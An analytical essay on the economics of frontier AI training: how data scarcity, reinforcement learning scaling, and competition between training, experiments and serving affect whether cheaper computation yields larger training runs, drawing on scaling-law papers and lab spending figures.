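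### Sparse models need more text

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are instead *mixtures of experts*, which have many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Only the parameters used on a given token, called active parameters, count towards N in the formula for training compute.

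Mixture-of-experts models reach a lower loss for a given amount of computation but require more text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the number of experts grows, the best model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that the optimal number of active parameters falls as models become sparser, at all five compute budgets it examines. If the best ratio for a very sparse model were 120 tokens per active parameter, a run of 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use 300 trillion tokens.

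Labs also often train a model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that at five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters, labs would run short of text a year earlier, when training runs reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

To see how large the shortfall could become, suppose the largest training run grows threefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, which is slower than the recent trend.

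| Year | Largest run | Tokens wanted, dense model | Tokens wanted, very sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 2028 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 170 trillion | 420 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 900 trillion | 2,200 trillion |

With 100 trillion distinct tokens, a lab in 2031 would have a ninth of the text it wanted for a dense model and less than a twentieth of what it wanted for a very sparse one. It could still carry out either run. For the dense model, it could train on its text three times and make the model three times as large as it otherwise would. The run would be worth its cost only if the model gained enough from the repeated text and extra parameters.

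A lab short of text could also make its models less sparse. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that denser models reason better when data is limited. A denser model with the same total number of parameters uses more computation per token, so data scarcity could lead labs to choose designs that need more computation.

### Repeating the same text

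One pass through the training data is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) showed that training for several epochs helps, though each one adds less than the last. Training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. Adding computer code to the text increased the supply by another factor of two.

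However, their formula assumes that repetition never hurts a model. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the damage grows faster than the number of repetitions and is greater for larger models. They conclude that beyond some point a lab should use extra computation for a larger model and fewer epochs. To test this, they trained models on 500 million tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten.

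Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs. Code tolerated less repetition than ordinary web text.

They also estimated the best way to use a fixed amount of text as computation grows. At first, the model and the number of epochs should grow together. With 1 billion distinct tokens, loss was lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Beyond that, more computation made the model worse within the range they tested. A lab in this position would not enlarge its run even if computation were free, so the price elasticity would be 0. With half as much text, the run reached this limit at about a quarter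 of the computation.

If the same proportions held for 100 trillion distinct tokens, the limit would be about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 100 times GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates across ten orders of magnitude. Chai and Xiong also trained without *weight decay*, a standard technique that reduces memorisation by keeping parameters small.

### Using more computation on fixed data

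Better training methods can move this limit a long way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With standard methods, loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, it kept falling as the model grew:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

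Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Training their largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, took about 1,100 times the computation that the Chinchilla rule gives for so little text. Standard training would have needed about twice as much text to match it.

*Ensembles*, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, did better still. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as standard training on 3.75 times as much text. The estimated factor for infinitely many, infinitely large models is 5.17. By the square-root rule, 5.17 times the text would supply a run about 27 times as large. Ensembles are expensive to serve, but a single small model trained on an ensemble's outputs kept 83 percent of the improvement.

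*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods with more computation, using 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe, loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. Adjusting weight decay and other settings to the size of the run and adding ensembling lowered loss to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. More computation still helped at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is over 30,000 times the amount the Chinchilla rule would assign to this much text.

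As budgets grew, the best size for each model in the ensemble and the best number of epochs levelled off, and nearly all further computation went into adding models. If labs did the same, the total computation behind a released system could keep growing while its largest single network stayed the same size. But by Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, for a lab with 100 trillion tokens of training data, a second model would become worthwhile only at about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the computation used in today's largest runs.

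All these models are tiny by frontier standards. Kim and colleagues found similar gains in data efficiency with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but nobody has published such a test with trillions.

### Making more text

Labs can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times, then trained a much smaller model on both the originals and the rewrites. The smaller model did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text, but the benefit levelled off at around 32 rewrites per document. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece led to the next raised the factor to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

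Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains. They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule calls for. A second model rephrased this text or turned it into questions, answers and explanations. Whenever training stalled, they retrained the second model to focus on what the model in training hadn't yet learned. This method got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much out of the text as repeating it did. The two larger models also beat models trained on the same amount of fresh text.

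In both studies, however, the model that wrote the text had learned from far more text than the model trained on its output. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge passed between the models, and a frontier lab has no model more knowledgeable than its own to learn from. But the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues offers some evidence that synthetic data can help without outside knowledge. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on both the original tokens and the generated text. The new model had a lower loss than the old one.

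Models trained repeatedly on other models' outputs can lose the variety of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk. Developers already use synthetic data in large training sets. The 10.6 trillion tokens described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) include synthetic code and explanations of code, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) tests rewritten web text on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, which is also where reinforcement learning has been most useful.

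### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to roughly 300 trillion text tokens and the video to roughly 1,350 trillion, but a language model may learn much less from a token of video than from a token of text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about another quadrillion tokens. Much of that text is of poor quality, and no lab is likely to get all of it because most of it is private and several competing companies control it.

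Even a large new source of data would not last long at current growth rates. Ten times as much data would be enough for a training run 100 times as large, but runs growing 5-fold a year would reach that size in less than three years.

### Whether scarce data raises the use of computation

Training a larger model, training for more epochs and generating synthetic data all use computation to make up for missing text, so a shortage of text could make labs want more computation. This is clearest for a lab that aims at a fixed level of performance, because it has to rely more on these methods when it has less text.

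But not all of that computation goes into the training run. Kim and colleagues generated about 3.7 billion tokens for their 32 versions of each document, using around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly ten times the computation needed to train a 300-million-parameter model on the original text for 16 epochs. The ratio was unusually high because the model generating the text was much larger than the one being trained. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the two models were the same size, generating each synthetic token would take about a third as much computation as training on it. The lab would spend part of its budget on generating text but would have more text for a larger run, and cheaper chips would lower the cost of both generation and training.

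A lab that weighs cost against benefit may still choose a smaller run than it would with unlimited text, because it gets less for its money. It also responds less to price. In the formula of Kim and colleagues, the reducible part of the loss shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N, and with a fixed number of epochs, computation grows in proportion to N. If the value of a run rises in proportion to the fall in loss, this is the ceiling case with *a* close to 1, so the price elasticity is about 0.5. Adding models to an ensemble gives about the same figure. Both enlarging the models and adding more of them could raise the elasticity to about 0.67. With unlimited text, the Chinchilla scaling law gives 0.87.

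Halving the price would therefore enlarge the run by about 40 to 60 percent instead of 83 percent, so limited data would only weaken the link between cheaper computation and larger runs. The elasticity would fall to 0 only if three conditions held at once. The lab would have to be unable to get more useful text from people, other media or models. Larger models and further epochs on its existing text would have to stop lowering loss, as they did in Chai and Xiong's experiments but not in those with strong weight decay. The lab would also need to have no other use for computation in the run, such as reinforcement learning.

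Even a weak break could make runs smaller if algorithms keep improving quickly. With chips and algorithms improving at recent rates, the largest run shrinks if the elasticity is below about 0.73 and nothing else changes. All the estimates for data-limited training are below that. But this assumes that better algorithms only save computation. If they also help models learn more from the same text, they relax the data limit and give labs a reason to train larger models again.

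## Reinforcement learning as a new use for cheap computation

A lab that has run out of useful text can still use computation for reinforcement learning (RL), because the model then learns from its own attempts at problems. Since late 2024, labs have expanded RL much faster than pre-training. For a while, this led the best-known lab to train a smaller flagship model, even though computation was getting cheaper.

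### How RL spends computation

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup. In the standard version, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems per round, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and a program checks the final answers. Before the next round, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely. The longest run, which used larger batches, lasted 7,400 rounds.

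The model learns from an attempt only if other attempts at the same problem got a different score. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, all 16 fail in 85 percent of cases, and the lab has paid for answers the model can't learn from. The same waste occurs when the model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, because all 16 attempts succeed just as often.

Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total arithmetic if the model learns from every attempt. But generation usually takes most of the chips' time. A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each new token, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. During an update, they can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. If chips run at 5 percent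 of their peak speed in generation and 30 percent in updates, generation takes two thirds of the time.

Denain and Wu therefore assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent for RL. Their appendix gives an even lower range for RL, 1 to 10 percent, so the true figure is very uncertain. At $2 an hour for an H800, 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $2.20 for pre-training at 25 percent utilisation and $5.60 for RL at 10 percent. At these rates, a lab that moved half of a fixed training budget from pre-training to RL would get 30 percent fewer FLOP.

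However, the price of generation may be falling faster than the price of a FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, chips' total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Their capacity to run agents therefore grew about 1.8-fold relative to their peak speed, and running agents resembles the generation stage of RL.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

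From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of OpenAI's main models used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an attempt to build it. OpenAI didn't have enough chips in one cluster, so it trained the model across several, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens to use the model, 15 and 10 times the prices of the earlier GPT-4o.

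By then OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. In September 2024 it introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, trained with RL to work through problems in many steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to this method rather than to a much larger training run.

Until then, labs had typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI uses this imbalance to explain GPT-5. Tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and far cheaper. If a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods let a lab match the performance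 of that $202 million run with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. But OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by applying the new methods to a run as large as GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and computation for the experiments this required, and larger models require more of both because they take longer to generate their attempts. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems, which take time to design and collect, and Anthropic's lead in coding made any delay damaging. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, though it could have achieved this by distilling a large model into a small one.

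Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much smaller GPT-5's training run was than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure inferred from its benchmark scores. But according to the essay on GPT-5, GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, $500 million would buy nearly four times as much computation as the database lists for GPT-4.5.

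### A pause at OpenAI

Because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about 80 percent in 2025, its flagship training run could shrink only if the run's share of that spending fell by at least 44 percent, or by more if OpenAI also paid less per FLOP. A new training method caused that drop, so this isn't evidence that lower prices led OpenAI to train smaller models. At higher prices, OpenAI would have had fewer chips for everything, and GPT-5 might have been even smaller.

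The advantage of RL was also bound to shrink, because it came from RL using little computation at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written in May 2025, collected the available evidence on how little. It estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1, a model comparable to o1, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model. This estimate was probably too high. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero, a closely related model, took 100,000 H800-hours of RL, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the RL stage took less than 1 percent of the computation used to pre-train its base model.

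OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, followed o1 by four months and used ten times as much computation, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning training. If RL starts at 1 percent of pre-training computation and grows tenfold every four months, while pre-training grows fivefold a year, RL catches up in about ten months. After that, tripling RL costs as much as tripling pre-training, and RL can grow only as fast as the lab's spending and cheaper chips allow. Epoch AI predicted this slowdown and, in its September 2025 essay, forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

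GPT-6 Astra confirmed this a year later. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on that many chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, which also mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for future work. The decline at OpenAI was therefore a pause of about a year and a half between record runs.

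OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and RL but does not give the split between them. The number of chips is weak evidence of the split. At 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need about five and a half months for 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the model's reported total. At 10 percent utilisation, a plausible figure for RL, they would need 17 months. Unless OpenAI used many more chips or lower precision, pre-training probably accounted for a large part of the total.

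### How far RL scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how the returns to RL diminish. They describe the share of problems that a model solves, its pass rate, with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on RL, M is the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For their best method, B was about 2, so the model makes 90 percent of its possible gain by three times M and 99 percent by ten times M. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

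Near the top of this curve, the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). If value rises in proportion to the pass rate, the elasticity is therefore 1/(1+B), or about a third. Halving the price of computation would then enlarge the RL stage by only 26 percent, less than it would enlarge even data-limited pre-training.

However, the ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one method, and a lab can raise it. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although the model improved more slowly at first. With a sixth of the RL computation, a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments. A lab that approaches a ceiling therefore has a reason to train a larger model or let it reason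 for longer, both of which use more computation.

It is also hard to predict where the curve will flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. One was the S-curve. In the other, each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score, which would mean an elasticity of 1. Both fitted almost equally well. When the runs were extended to nearly twice the computation, the model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly as the second formula predicted, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

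At the frontier, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that performance on the training problems rose steadily with each doubling of RL steps, and that performance on problems the model hadn't seen improved smoothly. But steps are only a rough measure of computation, because the length of the model's answers changed during training.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. A model can learn something from every token in pre-training, but an RL attempt at a task that it either passes or fails yields at most one bit of information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, RL on tasks that take a model a million tokens and that it completes half the time yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. If the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, an attempt yields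 0.08 bits on average.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* calculates from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL training computation must grow 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in the computation a model uses to answer. A forum version of the argument, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in RL computation, whereas it took a hundredfold increase in pre-training computation.

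If these numbers are right, multiplying RL compute by ten is worth a third as much as multiplying pre-training compute by ten. If value is logarithmic in both, a lab should spend a third as much on RL as on pre-training, which makes RL a quarter of the run's cost. So even on Ord's figures, RL remains a substantial part of large runs, though it can't keep growing much faster than the rest of the run for long.

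Returns to RL diminish faster than returns to pre-training only if RL's information per FLOP keeps falling, as it would if labs kept moving to longer tasks. If RL instead always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training to learn the same thing, each doubling of RL would still bring as much improvement as a doubling of pre-training. A bit of information about whether a program works may also be worth more to customers than a bit about the next word on a web page. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast.

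### Tasks, time and transfer

RL needs problems that can be scored reliably, and fewer of them remain useful as a model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any problem that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. Their dataset contained about 53,000 problems, far too few for a frontier run. Using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of GPT-6 Astra's reported total, would require about 400 million problems if each attempt took 10,000 tokens, but only 4 million if each took a million tokens. This assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters that makes 16 attempts at each problem and goes through the whole set ten times. Longer tasks reduce the number of problems a lab needs, but each one is harder to design.

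Labs can buy such problems. SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence* describes a new industry that sells human data and RL environments (simulated workplaces, programs and websites in which a model can practise). The industry's three largest companies, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annualised revenue of at least $1 billion. Meta expanded both problems and computation for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, scaling up training on coding tasks while making the environments more diverse, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.

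Better chips don't make human-written problems cheaper. If problems make up half the cost of RL and a lab needs more of them in proportion to computation, halving the price of computation cuts the total cost by only a quarter. A lab with a fixed budget could then do a third more RL, rather than the twice as much it could do if computation were the only cost. The cost of problems matters less for long tasks, because computation makes up more of the total. For the model above, at 10 percent utilisation, the computation for 16 attempts at a problem costs about 70 cents if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and about $70 if each takes a million.

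Long tasks also take time that can't easily be shortened by spending more money. At 100 tokens per second, a million-token attempt lasts almost three hours, and tests or web searches make it longer. If every round had to wait for its last attempt to finish, 7,400 rounds would take 2.3 years. Khatri and colleagues avoid much of the waiting by updating the model while it is still writing, and found that training worked best when updates could run up to eight rounds ahead of the attempts. That could shorten the run to three or four months. More chips would let the model make more attempts at once, but they wouldn't make any single attempt faster. Cheaper chips could still make the run larger by allowing bigger batches, which raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

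What a model learns in RL doesn't always carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen3 better at programming but not at everything else. If this holds for larger models, RL on mathematics and code will do little for work that computers can't easily score. Demand for computation could also rise, since a lab would need separate RL for each kind of work it wanted to sell.

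RL often makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve without enlarging the set of problems it can solve. After RL, Cheng and colleagues' models were usually better at mathematics on the first try, but they often solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 tries at each. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen3 rarely solved at first, RL raised the model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 tries. Where RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, further progress depends on better pre-training.

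### Larger runs, or computation that FLOP counts miss

Whether RL leads to larger runs in the long term depends partly on whether it replaces pre-training or makes it more valuable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this with small models that were pre-trained on human chess games and then trained on chess puzzles with RL. The more games a model was pre-trained on, the faster it improved during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew, but the best amount of pre-training also increased.

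If frontier models behave the same way, RL increases the demand for large runs, because it gives labs a second way to use computation and makes the first more valuable. GPT-5 shows RL can reduce that demand for a year or two, when a new method is cheap and a lab is in a hurry. GPT-6 Astra's size suggests this effect has passed, at least at OpenAI.

But a count of pre-training FLOP would miss much of the growth. The table shows a run in which pre-training stays the same while RL grows a hundredfold, from 1 percent of pre-training to 100 percent. It assumes H800s at $2 an hour, with 30 percent utilisation in pre-training and 10 percent in RL.

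| | RL at 1% of pre-training | RL equal to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Whole run | 5.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of the run | $0.96 billion | $3.7 billion |

Pre-training doesn't grow at all, but the whole run doubles and its cost nearly quadruples. Even the total leaves out some computation that contributes to the model. Epoch AI points out that if a lab uses a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count as well.

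RL also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate the size of training runs. Epoch AI doesn't infer the training computation of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because these models also score higher when they use more computation for each answer.

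## Competition for chips between training, experiments and serving users

A lab that could make good use of a larger training run may still spend its extra computation on something else. The chips that train a model can also be used to run experiments, generate synthetic data or serve customers. If these uses reduce the share of computation left for the largest run enough, that run may not grow even when the lab has several times as much computation as before.

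### How labs divide their computation

Labs rarely publish how they divide their computation, but some figures have appeared in news reports and IPO filings. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training, and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. The first figure comes from reporting by The Information. The second is less certain because Epoch AI derived it from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

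Anthropic reported total compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 in its IPO filing. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. For OpenAI, subtracting research compute from the cloud spending listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a rough figure for serving.

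| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3 billion | under 33% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
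| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The OpenAI figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, which would raise the share used to serve users in 2025 to about 56 percent.

Final training runs are a small part of the research column, from 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024 to 22.6 percent at MiniMax. For the two Chinese labs, Denain and Wu compared each company's reported spending with the estimated cost of the models it released, shifted by one quarter because a lab pays for a model some months before its release. They then ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without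 the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent.

A year's final training runs together took roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending, including the cost of serving customers, compared with 18 percent of MiniMax's and 12 percent of Z.ai's. Their share of the FLOP was probably higher. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30 percent utilisation and the rest of its research 15 percent, the final runs' 9.6 percent share of research spending paid for about 17.5 percent of the research FLOP.

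Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works instead of finding it through experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show whether the prediction is right.

### A growing total and a shrinking share

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that a lab goes from 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.6 million in a year, while the largest run's share of its computation halves from 4 to 2 percent. At 30 percent utilisation:

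- In the first year, the lab performs 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and its largest run uses 1.5 × 10²⁶.
- In the second year, it performs 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, and its largest run uses 3 × 10²⁶.

The run doubles in size even though its share halves. It would stay the same size only if its share fell to 1 percent and then fell by three quarters every year after that.

Cheaper chips are only part of the reason the lab's total computation quadrupled. If computation per dollar rose by 49 percent, the lab's budget must have grown 2.7-fold. Without better chips, the training run would have grown 1.34-fold instead of doubling, so cheaper computation still made the run 49 percent larger. Cheaper computation would have made no difference to the run's size only if the lower price had itself caused the run's share of the total to fall by a third, say from 3 to 2 percent.

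Cheaper computation could reduce training's share of a lab's budget if demand for serving is more elastic than demand for training. Suppose a lab splits a fixed budget equally between training and serving, and the price of computation halves. Without the budget limit, the lab's elasticity of demand would be 1.5 for serving and 0.87 for training (the Chinchilla figure). The lab moves money towards serving until the last dollar is worth the same in both uses. The computation used for serving then grows by 136 percent and that used for training by 64 percent, so training's share of the budget falls from 50 to 41 percent.

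Training can't shrink in an example like this. If it did, its marginal value would rise, and the lab would have to cut serving too to keep their marginal values equal. But the lab now has twice as much computation, so at least one of the two must grow. Competition from serving can therefore weaken the effect of cheaper chips on training, but it can't reverse that effect unless something else also changes, such as the value of a given amount of training.

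### Smaller models trained for longer

A lab that expects to serve many customers has a reason to train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call *over-training*. Halving the number of parameters halves the computation needed to serve the model. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model half the ideal size needs 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss, so training it takes 1.21 times as much computation. A model a quarter of the ideal size needs 11.6 times as much text and 2.9 times as much computation.

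The table shows the total computation used to train and serve each model over its life, as a multiple of the computation needed to train the full-size model. All three models have the same loss.

| Computation to serve the full-size model | Full size | Half size | Quarter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

The full-size model is cheapest if the lab serves it little, and the quarter-size model is cheapest if the lab serves it a lot. More customer demand therefore leads to a smaller model but a larger training run for the same quality. If serving only took chips away from training, more demand would instead shrink the training run.

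Scarce text limits how far a lab can shrink a model. For a run of GPT-6 Astra's reported size, halving the model would raise the text needed from 58 trillion tokens to about 140 trillion. A quarter-size model would need about 670 trillion, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of text.

Labs also have less incentive to over-train if serving becomes cheaper relative to training. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reports test results for the company's own inference chip. If such chips make serving much cheaper, a lab saves less by shrinking its models, and it could get the same quality by training a larger model with fewer FLOP. Cheaper serving could therefore make training runs smaller.

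### Longer answers instead of larger runs

A lab can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. Under the rule of thumb in *Train once, deploy many*, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using ten times as much computation for each answer.

Whether the larger or smaller training run requires less total compute depends on how many answers the model will produce. Suppose the model from the larger run needs 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce an answer of the required quality, which is what a model with 100 billion active parameters uses to write 5,000 tokens, and the model from the smaller run needs 10¹⁶ FLOP. The larger run uses an extra 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and saves 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so it breaks even after 100 billion answers. If each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users asked one such question a day, that would take 100 days. A lab that only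 wanted to work on a million research problems would use far less compute by running the smaller model for longer on each problem.

More generally, let C be the training compute, Q the number of answers and K/C the computation per answer, where K depends on the quality required. The total is

C + Q × K/C

which is lowest when C = √(QK). Training and serving then take equal amounts of computation. If customers want four times as many answers, the best run is twice as large. If the trade-off is less favourable to training, so that ten times the training only cuts the computation per answer to about a third, training should take a third of the total instead of half. The best run would still grow with the number of answers.

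The price of computation doesn't appear in the formula for C because it affects both terms equally. Cheaper computation therefore enlarges the run only if customers buy more answers or better answers become worth paying for. If halving the price doubled the number of answers and quality stayed the same, the run would grow by 41 percent.

However, longer reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. It can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned, for example. So labs will still need larger training runs for some kinds of improvement, however cheap inference becomes.

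### Revenue lost to training

When a lab trains a model on chips that could have served customers, it gives up the revenue those customers would have brought. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, based on the quarterly figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It spent less than $3 billion on computation for serving, so each dollar of that computation brought in at least $5.50. The margin in the title of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) would imply about $6.70 per dollar if that margin counts only the cost of serving.

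At $5.50 of revenue per dollar of chips, a training run that occupied $500 million worth of chips would cost Anthropic $2.75 billion in revenue. This estimate is probably far too high, because the $5.50 is an average. Anthropic would lose that much only if customers were waiting to buy at current prices and it couldn't rent more chips to serve them.

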